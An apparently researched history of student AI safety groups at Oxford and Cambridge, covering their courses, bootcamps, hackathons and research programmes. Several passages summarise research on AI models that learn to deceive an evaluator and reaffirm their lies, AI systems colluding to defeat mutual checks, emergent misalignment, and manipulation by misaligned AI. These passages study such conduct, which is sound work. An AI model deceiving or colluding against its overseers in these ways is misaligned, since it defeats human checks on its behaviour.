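The Stanford organisers had also noticed that committed members could conclude from reading and discussion that AI was the most pressing problem, and then find that they had neither the skills nor the opportunities to do anything about it.

In early 2022 an EA organiser argued that university groups should not turn towards AI safety, as the organiser had heard many were considering. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic, an AI company, had attracted about 100 applicants for every place, most of them underqualified. The organiser thought a society would struggle to hold together around a cause in which fewer than one in a hundred members could get a job. The organiser also doubted that general university groups were the best way to produce qualified applicants, because student clubs spend so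 much time on things other than developing skills. This description fits EA Oxford fairly well, since its week consisted of co-working, a drop-in discussion and free pizza.

But this argument applies to student clubs in general, including AI safety clubs. The organiser proposed that people leave their groups and work on recruitment, while students learnt from EA Cambridge's online course and from workshops shared between universities. In one reply, the Georgia Tech group argued that good jobs in ordinary AI are also hard to get, yet university AI clubs are popular and presumably help their members. The ratio of 100 to one might also be due more to vague job adverts than to the applicants, since the companies had listed very few hard requirements.

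A separate group therefore has an advantage in training only if it does something different. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* suggested that discussions might suit future conceptual researchers, but that machine learning students were probably more interested in projects and building skills. It cited organisers at the University of Southern California, who included many technical projects in their introductory curriculum and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in the first semester.

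Jessica McCurdy was more doubtful in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (McCurdy, 2023), a companion piece to Jeyapragasan's. She listed the people the field seemed to need, such as theorists, senior researchers and project managers, and asked how to find more of them. Her suggestions included global talent searches, recruiting from PhD programmes and perhaps workplace groups, but not social clubs for undergraduates, except perhaps ones like those at Harvard and MIT. She called this her weakest point, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who would copy an EA society and change only the subject of the talks. The Oxford and Cambridge groups both had an answer to it, because each set up supervised research projects in its first year.

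Jeyapragasan gave two more reasons to expect a specialised group to do better at this. Graduate students and professors, who can supervise research, had been much more willing to engage with AI safety groups than with EA ones. The organisers also have to learn the subject to run the group, so they can move into research later. That makes the job more attractive to students who don't want a career in community building.

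### What would EA societies lose?

Students in an EA society consider which problems most deserve their time, whereas an AI safety group is dedicated to one problem from the start. Jeyapragasan replied that members of an AI safety group still have to set priorities, because they must choose between options such as theoretical research, policy and work inside AI companies. That is true, but the choice is narrower, and members are unlikely to suggest to one another that they would do more good by working on a different problem, such as malaria.

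*Why EA Community building* (2023), written from the perspective of the Centre for Effective Altruism's groups team, accepted the main case for AI safety groups. Talking about AI safety is the most straightforward way to get people to work on it, and EA would put off some talented people. But the paper also argued that some people who want to know how to do the most good would never go to a talk on machine learning. The risks from AI may also turn out differently from what people in EA expect, which would leave little of a movement that had put everything into AI.

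McCurdy also warned in the piece that if all the best organisers chose AI safety, EA groups might become irrelevant or disappear. She recalled that EA groups had themselves crowded out almost all the university groups for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Her worry seems to have been reasonable. Another EA organiser later reported, from conversations with others, that many EA groups had closed or shrunk, largely because people had left to run AI safety groups.

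McCurdy thought EA groups were also better at teaching people to reason carefully, although she was not especially impressed by either kind of group. Jeyapragasan agreed that AI safety groups had emphasised this less than they should, and said that bringing it up in them felt slightly unnatural.

However, EA societies don't always compare causes much. A former president of Columbia's society complained in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) that every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who arrived already committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology. He partly blamed himself. At the end of one introductory fellowship, he had asked his five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety, neither of whom had any background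 in it, to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships. He didn't follow up with the other three.

If many societies worked like this, separation would harm EA less than its defenders feared, because they were already comparing causes mainly to introduce AI, and it might even help. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied to the Columbia post that AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement. Global health and animal welfare had their own movements before EA took them up, but AI safety had largely grown up inside EA, and he worried that it would end up "eating EA". One reader objected that some people reach AI safety by applying EA principles, and that it would be perverse to push them out of EA for taking the principles seriously, which implied that the remedy was to teach those principles better.

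The following month, Barnes (2023) proposed an arrangement much like MacAskill's in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. He wanted EA and AI safety to "grow into new fields rather than into each other". AI safety would grow among people who work on AI and machine learning, while EA would grow in other causes and as a general movement for doing good. Ideally, AI safety would become like global health, a field that has EA as one contributor but would exist without it. Barnes described this as rough speculation.

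His readers disagreed about the consequences. One compared EA to a university, which still has a purpose after its students graduate and go elsewhere. Another thought people in global health were most likely to leave if AI came to dominate EA, because they had many other places to go. EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health. A third wanted more overlap, because people who work on animal welfare might notice that most thinking about safe AI considers only human interests.

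Barnes was writing about whole movements, but the Oxford organisers had already tried his proposal on a small scale by setting up their group outside EA Oxford, which continued alongside it. Most of the objections to separation are much weaker where a university has enough organisers for both, and McCurdy's own rough picture of the future included both kinds of group at the leading universities for AI. The choice is much harder where there are only one or two capable people, who can run only one society.

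80,000 Hours has since made AI its focus, but Koehler (2025) argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that her team there should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the EA community.

### Did the FTX scandal cause the split?

One possible explanation for the separate groups is that organisers wanted names with no connection to EA after the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was one of EA's best-known supporters and largest donors, and a court later convicted him of fraud.

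The collapse of FTX cannot explain why the groups were founded, because it happened in November 2022, after the Oxford group launched in January and CAISH in September.

Some students already had a poor impression of EA before FTX collapsed. The future president of Columbia's society had heard a rumour that it was a cult, apparently by early 2022, and some of the Stanford students who liked AI safety had already decided against the EA fellowship. Organisers may therefore have separated the groups in 2022 partly to avoid the EA label, but FTX was not the reason.

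FTX's collapse may have led organisers to separate the two kinds of group further. In 2023, Jeyapragasan gave EA's damaged reputation as one of his reasons for preferring AI safety groups. He also thought such groups could more easily spend money on salaries, offices and large venues, because this spending looks strange in a student society that talks about charity. But he had seen the collapse affect students at top universities much less than he expected. Most of them took FTX as proof that cryptocurrency was crazy or fake, and he cited a survey in which only 20 per cent of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX.

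About 15 organisers of AI safety groups later disagreed at a workshop about whether their groups should actively distance themselves from EA. Some worried about EA's reputation, or thought the connection would deter students interested in AI. Others valued the motivation that EA gave people, and several groups shared organisers with an EA society. Nine said it was not fine to hold joint socials with the local EA group, while three or four said it was. All agreed that a group should collaborate with its university's AI club.

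Neither Oxford nor Cambridge shows a clear break with EA after the scandal. OAISI didn't mention EA in its published reasons for becoming independent in 2024. In Cambridge, the ties were still close in March 2023, four months after the collapse, when Cambridge Effective Altruism received the grant for Cambridge AI Safety Labs. Good Ventures lists that grant under growing the EA community, while Open Philanthropy refers to the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

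CAISH's founders may have shared some of Oxford's reasons, but even Erlebach's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time* (2023) didn't explain why the group was separate from EA Cambridge. Jeyapragasan included Cambridge among the universities where AI safety programmes had attracted far more students than EA ones, but he was writing nine months after CAISH began, so this may be a result of the separation rather than a reason for it.

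CAISH's *Mission* page doesn't mention effective altruism, but it makes the movement's familiar argument that the threat from AI is enormous and neglected. CAISH is also listed in the EA Forum's directory of groups. When Harrison advertised there for another director in February 2025, he listed being paid to think about "the EA/AI safety community" as one of the job's attractions. His wording implied that the two were still a single community.

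## What did the reading groups, courses, bootcamps and hackathons consist of?

In 2022, students could go to the Oxford group's talks without preparing or promising to come back. Both groups later ran bootcamps with up to two weeks of full-time programming, and CAISH's first bootcamp had more than six applicants per place.

The organisers of the OxAI Safety Hub estimated from surveys how many people at their nine speaker events had a STEM background, so the figure covers only those who responded. They thought a significant part of the value came from the friendly socials after the talks, which they called "high-retention", presumably because much of the audience stayed. EA Cambridge's online socials for AGISF had drawn about ten people each the summer before, but attending those meant logging in to another call, which is much harder than staying in a room after a talk.

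Besides its introductory talks in October 2024, OAISI held a symposium on communication, media and advocacy in AI safety. Anyone interested could also book a one-to-one conversation with a committee member.

### Introductory courses

The AGISF course involved weekly reading and small-group discussion, and required a longer commitment. Oxford's 65 sign-ups in 2022 filled 11 cohorts of about six people each, the largest cohort size that EA Cambridge had used. Unless some people led more than one cohort, the group needed 11 facilitators, which is a lot for a society in its first year.

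The organisers didn't report how many of the people who signed up finished. If they attended at the same rate as participants in EA Cambridge's 2021 online round, about 46 of them went to at least three-quarters of their discussions. The true figure could be higher, because people may be less likely to drop out of a group that meets in person, or lower, because signing up takes less commitment than applying and being accepted.

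There are no known figures for how many people joined CAISH's introductory reading groups, which used the same curriculum.

By early 2025 OAISI had moved to a lighter format. Its AI Safety Fellowship that term took two hours a week for six weeks, with no homework. Participants met in cohorts of five to eight and did all the reading during the session, as members of the Harvard group also did. The facilitator arranged the meeting times, brought snacks and printed readings, and answered questions on Slack between sessions. OAISI paid facilitators by the hour.

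Reading during the session avoids the common problem of people arriving unprepared for a discussion group, but it also means covering much less. Someone who did everything in the 2021 AGISF course spent about four hours a week on it for seven weeks, or 28 hours, while the whole OAISI fellowship took 12 hours.

The fellowship spent its first three weeks on broad strategic questions about the risks from advanced AI. In the last three, participants joined either a technical or a governance cohort and studied the most promising ways of reducing those risks. This second half required a separate acceptance, so a place on the fellowship guaranteed only the first three weeks. OAISI hoped to admit people who were already concerned about extreme risks, and people with a technical or policy background who wanted to evaluate the case for working on them. The fellowship provisionally replaced a Strategy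 Fellowship with similar aims, which OAISI had run the previous autumn.

Cambridge's nearest equivalent in early 2025 was the Fast-Track, a six-week course that took three to five hours a week, including reading, assignments and social events. It began with one to three introductory workshops, according to CAISH's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*. Participants then chose from workshops and lectures by academics and professionals, and had to attend at least four to complete the course. Some sessions involved programming in Python, and others were about policy. The questions included when AI might surpass human abilities in all relevant domains, whether sanctions on the semiconductor industry would make competition between the major powers better or worse, and how to reverse engineer a neural network.

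This gave participants a lot of choice, but two people could complete the course having shared little beyond the introduction. In an AGISF cohort, by contrast, everyone read the same texts and met with the same group each week.

CAISH didn't require any background in AI, but it selected participants again partway through. Only those who had attended the introductory workshops and completed the assignments satisfactorily could go on to the advanced workshops. Organisers learn more about someone from a few weeks of work than from an application form, but a second selection also makes the course less welcoming to people who are only curious.

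The course was open to Cambridge students and to professionals and other students from the Cambridge and London areas. All the workshops took place in Cambridge, usually with dinner or snacks, and CAISH could sometimes pay the train fare from London. In its application form, CAISH's *AI Safety Fast Track* (2025), it asked people to write their own answers, because it found the use of language models obvious and often harmful to an application. (It credited the definitions of machine learning terms on the course's own web page to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

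No enrolment figures are known for the Fast-Track or the OAISI fellowship, so it is unclear whether either reached as many people as Oxford's AGISF did in 2022.

### Meetings for people who knew the basics

By 2025 OAISI held separate meetings for researchers, which avoided the mixed levels of Cambridge's old discussion group. At its Monday evening technical roundtables, researchers shared new developments in technical AI safety and discussed them over dinner. People had to apply to attend.

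OAISI also ran a specialist reading group on AI control, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they are trying to get around their developers' safeguards. The group filled up, and OAISI offered to help people who wanted to start small reading groups on other subjects.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub held regular discussions of papers with guest researchers from DeepMind, the university and other institutions. The format was close to that of the seminar Beth Barnes and others had run in Cambridge from 2017, except that newcomers now had introductory courses to take first.

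CAISH also ran residential workshops twice a year, in winter and spring, usually from Friday evening to Monday morning. CAISH's *Overnight Workshops* lists talks, small-group discussions, "speed meetings" and walkthroughs of research among the main activities, and CAISH also set aside time for socialising and being outdoors. Past speakers came from DeepMind, the AI safety organisations Apollo Research, Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society. CAISH generally invited its members and everyone enrolled in its programmes, so students on introductory courses could spend the weekend with people who worked in the field. It paid for all the food and accommodation.

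### Project evenings

Both groups also held a weekly session for people to work on their own projects. OAISI's ran on Thursday evenings during term in the Computer Science department, at first from five to nine and later from six. OAISI provided pizza and a list of project ideas.

CAISH held its sessions on Wednesdays from 2 to 6 pm during one or more Lent terms (January to March). A project could be a piece of research, a start-up idea, a policy question or just a few papers on one topic. The organisers offered help with project management, introductions to possible mentors and perhaps money for computing. They hoped each project would produce something by the end of term, even if only a blog post or a rough draft, and offered up to £2,000 in prizes for the best projects.

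The prizes and the deadline were probably meant to address the format's main weakness, that people can easily drift away from a project when nobody is waiting for the result. It is unclear how many people attended these sessions in either city or what they produced.

### The Cambridge bootcamps

Reading groups need little more than a room and a facilitator, but few students can learn machine learning in two hours a week. CAISH ran its first bootcamp in January 2023, four months after the group began. Barnard, Hardie and colleagues advertised it in *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK* as a camp from 2 to 10 January for people with little or no experience of machine learning who wanted to work on technical AI safety. The four organisers, who included Hannah Erlebach, used the first two weeks of the curriculum from MLAB, the Redwood Research bootcamp that two people from Oxford's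 events had joined the previous summer.

Participants worked through the material at their own pace, with mentors there to answer questions. The organisers offered mentors £200 a day and let them sign up for any combination of half and full days, which made it easier to recruit people with other jobs. They also let some participants attend online, but set a higher bar for them because they expected progress to be much harder online.

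The first bootcamp had 125 applicants for 20 places. CAISH planned to take 20 to 25 people for its second, from 26 March to 8 April 2023, and expected at least as much competition. It was free, with accommodation included and some help with travel.

CAISH's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* asked for familiarity with Python and basic linear algebra (vectors and matrices), but no machine learning. Successful applicants also had to do 12 to 24 hours of preparation, at least as long as OAISI's fellows later spent on their whole course. The January participants had ranged from first-year undergraduates to experienced software engineers, and shared preparation was one way to bring such a group closer to the same level.

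During the camp, participants built neural networks in PyTorch, a programming library. They were to start with ResNets, which recognise images, and progress to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The curriculum also covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards). Participants programmed in pairs, and paid teaching assistants helped when they got stuck. Rudolf Laine, one of the January assistants, told potential successors that debugging other people's code was "surprisingly fun and rewarding".

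### ARBOx

Oxford's bootcamp, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx), came two years later and first ran from 6 to 17 January 2025. OAISI modelled it on the Cambridge bootcamp but took the content from ARENA, a five-week training programme for people who want to do technical AI safety research. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) described the ideal participant as someone with a fairly strong technical background who lacked experience of transformers or mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a network's internal workings.

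ARBOx started at a more advanced level than the Cambridge camps, going more or less straight to transformers. Participants needed some knowledge of AI safety as well as Python and linear algebra. OAISI later gave AI Safety Fundamentals as an example of enough preparation. A student could take an introductory course in one term and apply for ARBOx in the following vacation.

The second round ran from 30 June to 11 July 2025. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025) was mainly for postgraduates and working professionals, but strong undergraduates could apply, and OAISI particularly encouraged Oxford students to do so. The third round probably took place in January 2026, since OAISI liked to use the two weeks between New Year and the start of term. The fourth was due to run from 28 June to 10 July 2026 at Trajan House, an office building in Oxford.

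A typical day began with lectures on part of the syllabus. Researchers gave short talks over lunch, and participants spent the afternoon programming in pairs with help from teaching assistants. In 2026 OAISI also planned evening socials. Like CAISH, it charged nothing and provided accommodation for people from outside the city.

OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) warned that many more applicants met the technical requirements than there were places, but didn't say how many. Graduate or professional experience counted in an applicant's favour.

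OAISI also planned a second stream that year for people who wanted to do something other than research, but later dropped it without giving a reason. Participants would have practised explaining AI risk to the public, evaluating projects and grant applications, forecasting, and setting up new organisations. OAISI thought people probably underrated these careers. Each day would have combined a talk or an organiser-led session with a group activity, such as a writing sprint or a tabletop exercise in which people act out their response to an imagined event, and participants would also have worked on a longer project. OAISI had warned applicants that the stream depended on their number and suitability. It said it might run the stream in future.

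### What could participants do at the end?

A reading group can teach people what interpretability researchers hope to achieve and why others doubt that they will succeed. At ARBOx, participants wrote their own version of GPT-2 small, the smallest in a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The model converts a passage into lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use information from earlier in the passage. Coding attention exposes misunderstandings that people can miss in discussion, because the program crashes or the model produces nonsense.

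Participants also replicated one or two pieces of published research. OAISI's usual example was Redwood Research's IOI paper, which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Anna". Some of the model's components detect that Tom's name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining one. To reproduce this, participants have to examine the model's internals, alter particular components and measure how the answer changes.

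By 2026 OAISI was also suggesting more recent work, such as research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing, like writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The suggestions included a short introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. AGISF participants had read about this method as a possible safety technique.

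Replication is a good exercise because participants can check their results against a known answer. For the same reason, it doesn't teach them how to choose an unanswered question or tell when a surprising result is wrong. Participants in the 2026 round were to finish with a small project of their own, but had very little time for it. Mentored research programmes gave people months to learn these skills.

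The best evidence of what people thought they had learnt comes from OAISI's surveys. James Lester, OAISI's president, who had worked on the second and third rounds of ARBOx, reported the results in an online discussion about whether programmes like ARENA mainly taught skills or mainly gave talented people a credential. On average, participants rated their agreement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills at 9.15 out of 10, much higher than their agreement with statements about its value as a credential. Lester also reported that people who had already done safety research found it no less useful for their skills than other participants did. One might expect them to find it less useful if they were coming for the credential, but he thought participants differed in too many other ways to conclude much from this.

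He thought that much of ARBOx's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which would be hard to get by studying the ARENA material alone. If so, the other participants may have mattered almost as much as the syllabus. Richard Ren, a University of Pennsylvania undergraduate who attended CAISH's first bootcamp, similarly thought his time there had been at least three to five times as productive as studying alone. He also said that conversations with other participants, including an economics PhD student, had changed how he thought about his career.

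CAISH chose Ren's comments for an advertisement, so they are not a fair sample. Lester's figures are better evidence, but people tend to be generous at the end of an intense fortnight with new friends and may not yet know which skills they will keep. Lester acknowledged that such reports can mislead, and OAISI was following up with participants after six months.

People in the same discussion also disagreed about whether ARENA needed five weeks if two had worked so well at Oxford. Lester accepted that many people might get more than 40 per cent of ARENA's value in 40 per cent of the time, and he wanted more short bootcamps. But he thought that people with five weeks to spare would usually learn more from the full course. Of the 19 people who answered the survey for the second ARBOx, 14 were happy with its length, five wanted it longer and nobody wanted it shorter. They had chosen a two-week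 course, so it is not surprising that most of them liked its length.

### Hackathons

Some people from CAISH's first bootcamp soon had a chance to try original research. On 20 January 2023, ten days after the camp was due to end, Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, opened a weekend hackathon on mechanistic interpretability. Teams of two to six had about 48 hours to investigate a question about how neural networks work. Entrants were asked to rate one another's projects on their relevance to safety, contribution to interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility (Alignment Jam, 2023). Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made the final choice from 15 submissions, and the winners shared $2,200.

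According to CAISH, the teams in first and second place came from the participants and teaching assistants at its January bootcamp. The winners, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, studied how GPT-2 predicts "an" instead of "a", a choice that depends on the following word, which the model hasn't generated yet.

They used a technique called activation patching. As *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits* explains, they saved the model's internal activity as it processed a sentence about climbing an apple tree and picking something, where the next word should be "an". They then ran the model on the same sentence with "lemon" in place of "apple", and replaced parts of its activity with the saved values. If replacing one part makes the model more likely to predict "an", that part is probably involved in the choice. They narrowed the search to a single neuron in GPT-2 Large, a bigger version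 of the model, that was crucial for predicting "an". Nanda was surprised that it worked so cleanly. He found the patching results convincing, but thought the rest of the evidence was weaker.

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer came second with a study of how GPT-2 small predicts "he" or "she". They found a set of components that did the task 65 per cent as well as the whole model and made up 5 per cent of its components, counting each component once for every position in the sentence. Nanda liked the project but thought the 5 per cent figure made the result look better than it was, because most positions probably had nothing to do with the task.

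These results were impressive for a weekend, and Mathwin praised the bootcamp warmly afterwards. But they don't show what a typical beginner could do after nine days, because the teams included teaching assistants, whom the organisers had hired because they already knew the material, and there were only 15 submissions. CAISH also didn't run the hackathon. One submission came from an Oxford site, but it is unclear who hosted that site, and no Cambridge site was listed.

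There is no sign that either group has organised a hackathon. Oxhack, Oxford's annual student-led hackathon, appears to be separate from OAISI. Arjun Khandelwal, a member of OAISI's committee in 2025, helped to run both Oxhack and OAISI's project evenings, but he listed them as separate activities.

The groups had a clearer but still limited part in a one-day contest in London in 2026, where 25 technical students from Oxford competed against 25 from Cambridge. BlueDot Impact's *Oxbridge Varsity Hackathon 2026* (2026) names BlueDot Impact, Pareto and several individuals as the organisers, and CAISH, OAISI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Teams worked on projects in AI security and computational science for a £5,000 cash prize. Other prizes included a month's stay in a house for programmers, and invitations or fast-tracked applications to programmes at CAISH,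 OAISI and BlueDot Impact. It is unclear who won or what they built.

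## How did the student research programmes work, and what did they publish?

Bootcamps taught people to reproduce published results. A student attempting original research usually needed an experienced researcher to suggest a question and notice mistakes. Many students wanted this help, but few researchers could offer it, and supervising took time from their own work.

The Oxford organisers tried to address the shortage of supervisors with Labs, in which a team of students shared one supervisor. In September 2022 they reported that this took only about an hour a week of the supervisor's time and seemed to work well both for training students and for producing research. They thought saving supervisors' time would be particularly valuable if a lack of mentors was what limited the field's growth.

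### How a Labs project worked

Students at Oxford took AGISF before joining a Labs project, partly so that the organisers could find out who cared about safety. Research projects are so popular with machine learning students that an open programme might have attracted many who mainly wanted to make AI more capable, and the organisers would have used scarce supervision to help them do so.

One critic doubted that discussion groups would attract talented students as effectively as research projects would. The critic suggested a technical training course instead, with papers to read and programming assignments. Organisers could use the course to judge how much each person cared about safety. Frequent conversation about AI risk at socials, and dinners with safety researchers, might also change the attitudes of people who came for the research. This could work, but students would have a reason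 to exaggerate their concern about safety if they knew a research place depended on it.

The later steps are clearest in the larger version of Labs that AI Safety Hub ran from 2023. The organisers recruited supervisors and chose a list of projects. Participants then said which projects they preferred, and in 2023 everyone got one of their top choices, according to LASR Labs, as the programme was later called. Each team worked on its question between meetings with its supervisor, while AI Safety Hub's staff managed the project. At the end, the team wrote up its results as a paper.

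The student group also continued to run a lighter version, in which participants spent about five hours a week for eight weeks on a small project. That is about 40 hours each, enough for a modest experiment but rarely for a paper. Someone who ran the group for a year thought afterwards that it could have changed plans more easily if it had not committed to longer projects.

### AI Safety Hub Labs in 2023

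In summer 2023 AI Safety Hub put participants in teams of three to five for 12 weeks of part-time or full-time research. It could not afford to pay them, although the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for student internships the year before. Each team was to produce a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop paper.

A supervisor who gave a team an hour a week would have spent 12 hours on the project, or 2.4 hours per participant in a team of five and 4 hours in a team of three. The 2023 teams had 22 members in all, so five supervisors could have covered the programme in a total of 60 hours. Meeting each participant alone for an hour a week would have taken 264 hours.

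Dividing the hours understates what each participant received, because the whole team could attend every meeting. The one-hour figure comes from the Oxford group's projects in 2022, and supervisors in 2023 may have spent longer, especially when they had drafts to read. The figure also leaves out the work of AI Safety Hub's staff. The model saved supervisors' time partly by giving some of their work to these staff, who were easier to find.

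### What the five teams found

Francis Rhys Ward's team studied whether language models learn to deceive. They trained models with rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and the models learnt to give false answers that the evaluator would accept. Because a false answer can be an honest error, the team developed a test of what a model accepts as true, and used it to find that the models did not always believe their own false answers. Larger models confined their lies more closely to the cases the evaluator got wrong, and learnt to do so from fewer of its errors. They also lied in new contexts and reaffirmed their lies, although nobody had trained them to do either.

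The team studied only deception that comes from a badly specified goal, a problem AGISF participants had learned about as outer alignment. They also assumed that the models had no self-awareness, so it was unclear whether the tests would work on self-aware models.

Nandi Schoots's team studied Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), a way of finding out what a model has learnt without relying on its answers. CCS trains a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether a sentence is true. It learns from pairs of contrasting statements, such as a claim and its denial, and nobody has to label which one is correct. The team wanted to know what the probe was detecting, and found that they could get similar probes by looking for a direction in the model's activity along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart, while the midpoints of all the pairs lie close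 together.

In a separate blog post, the team described several attacks that made language models answer questions badly. The attacks also harmed CCS, but it remained relatively accurate. This is encouraging for detecting when a model's answers differ from what it has learnt, though the team had tested few models and datasets. They also used labelled examples to choose a setting for their alternative method, which gave up one of the main advantages of CCS.

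Two teams studied reinforcement learning. Designers normally express a system's goal as a reward, a number for each step that depends only on the current situation and the system's action. Some natural tasks do not fit this form. Joar Skalse's team compared 17 ways of specifying a task, including several kinds of reward and a form of logic for describing events over time, and worked out which could express everything that another could. This matters for safety because most methods for learning a person's goal assume that an ordinary reward can represent it. The comparison covers only exact representation, so a method that falls short might still come close enough in practice.

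Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team studied which features of a text a language model learns to rely on when developers train it further with rewards. In their experiments, models tended to rely on the features that were easiest to extract from what they had already learnt. If the intended feature was hard to extract, a model needed more evidence to stop using an imperfect shortcut. The largest model the team tested was GPT-2 Large, and they did not know whether the result would hold for much more capable models.

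Lewis Hammond's team worked on collusion, in which AI systems cooperate for their own benefit at the expense of others. Several proposals for making AI safe have one system check or test another, and could fail if the two colluded. The team formally defined collusion and proposed three changes to the rules of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players get the best joint result by cooperating, but each gains in any single round by betraying the other. The team proved that all three changes reduce collusion and supported the proofs with simulations of simple learning agents. They left more complicated games, and the cost of making such changes, to future work.

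### How many of the papers did conferences accept?

AI Safety Hub first reported that workshops had accepted papers from three groups and that two more papers were under review. The accepted papers, on collusion, CCS and the effects of further training, were all for workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and usually have lower acceptance standards than its main programme.

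By spring 2024, four of the five groups had papers at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, another leading conference. This fits the earlier count of three if one of the papers under review was accepted later. The first three were all NeurIPS workshop papers, so the fourth was probably the one at ICLR, and it would have been either the paper on deception by Ward's team or the paper on specifying tasks by Skalse's team. Riggs and Robertson (2025), in *LASR Labs*, still gave the count as four out of five when they advertised a later round.

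This is a strong record for 12 weeks, and AI Safety Hub, which had mainly wanted to help people start doing research, was pleasantly surprised by the quality. The supervisors deserve some of the credit. Ward, for example, had already published a formal definition of deception in AI systems, so his team had earlier work to start from. The results show that beginners can contribute to a good paper when someone else has done the preliminary work, but they are weaker evidence that the beginners could have found the research question themselves.

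### The move to London

For summer 2024 the programme became London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs. Participants worked full-time from the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared with AI safety organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact. The programme still lasted 12 weeks, with teams of four. Participants received travel expenses and two meals each weekday, but apparently no stipend, which must have ruled out many people who could not live in London for a summer without an income.

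The organisers also set aside the first week for choosing a project, when participants studied and criticised about a dozen proposals before ranking them. Supervisors still proposed the questions, but participants had to think about why one might matter more than another, which people at bootcamps had little chance to practise. The organisers ran reading groups, talks, career coaching and sessions on machine learning, but only the checks on each team's progress were compulsory.

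That autumn LASR Labs changed its format again, advertising a spring 2025 round of 13 weeks with teams of three or four. Robertson (2024) told a mailing list for women in machine learning that the round would pay £11,000. The format has changed little since. The extra week became "week 0", for comparing projects, and teams have the remaining 12 weeks to write and submit a paper.

The summer 2026 intake was due to run from 20 July to 16 October, again paying participants £11,000, according to LASR Labs. For the next intake, from 11 January to 9 April 2027, LASR Labs has raised the payment to £15,000 and also pays for food, office space and flights. Applications closed on 20 September. Applicants have to pass a skills assessment and an interview, and offers go out in November. The organisers now also offer guidance on automating research.

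Labs began as a way for Oxford students to try research. Its successor, LASR Labs, is for people who hope to join a technical AI safety team within a year. In 2024 it asked applicants for "at least some machine learning experience", and it now asks for experience of machine learning engineering. Participants have included undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics.

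The publication record has also improved, from workshop papers in 2023 and 2024 to main-conference papers in 2025. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024, and NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 intake. LASR Labs reports three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, including one that the organisers chose for a talk, and a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, another large machine learning conference. No acceptance rate is known for the intakes after spring 2025, and LASR Labs would naturally mention its best results in an advertisement.

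Supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and several universities. One recent supervisor, Felix Hofstätter of Apollo, is almost certainly the same Felix Hofstätter who took part in Ward's deception project in 2023. The programme began because there were too few supervisors, and it seems to have helped Hofstätter become one.

### From Cambridge's first projects to MARS

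The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) ran supervised projects in its first year, but no papers from them are known. Its later programme, Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS), is much better documented.

The first round of MARS had begun by June 2024, when *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) was published. The paper thanked MARS for bringing some of its researchers together. It aimed to use an understanding of a model's internal workings to prove how well the model performs. Running a small model on every possible input is always enough to prove this, but the proof becomes impossibly long as the number of inputs grows. Someone who knows how the model reaches its answers may be able to cover many inputs with one argument.

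MARS also paid for computing and for the team's in-person working sessions. But the Alignment Research Center funded the project, and Paul Christiano, the center's founder, gave the initial support and research advice. The paper was therefore not the work of MARS alone, but it is good evidence that MARS could introduce people who went on to do serious work together.

A second paper shows more clearly how mentors and participants could divide the work. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes a framework for safety cases that address the risk of an AI system manipulating people. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Four of the authors wrote the paper. Two others came up with the project, gave direction and feedback throughout, and helped edit the paper. MARS supported the research, and Meridian, CAISH's parent organisation, helped the team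 meet in person.

When CAISH advertised the second round in late 2024, it said that earlier participants had published preprints and a paper at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. By spring 2025, its list of venues had grown to include NeurIPS, ICML and ControlConf, a conference on AI control. CAISH has not said how many teams took part in those rounds or how many published nothing, so its success rate can't be compared with that of LASR Labs.

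### Getting a place on MARS

The second round ran from January to April 2025, the third from July to September, and the fourth from December 2025 to February 2026. Everyone starts with a general application. In the second round, CAISH also asked some candidates to complete a coding test or written assignment, then passed the promising ones to mentors, who could set their own questions, interviews or take-home tasks (CAISH's *MARS 2.0*).

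Applying could take a lot of work. In the fourth round, applicants had a week for the second stage, which could include a recorded interview and up to two hours of questions for each mentor they applied to, according to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. Mentors could then ask for further interviews or tests.

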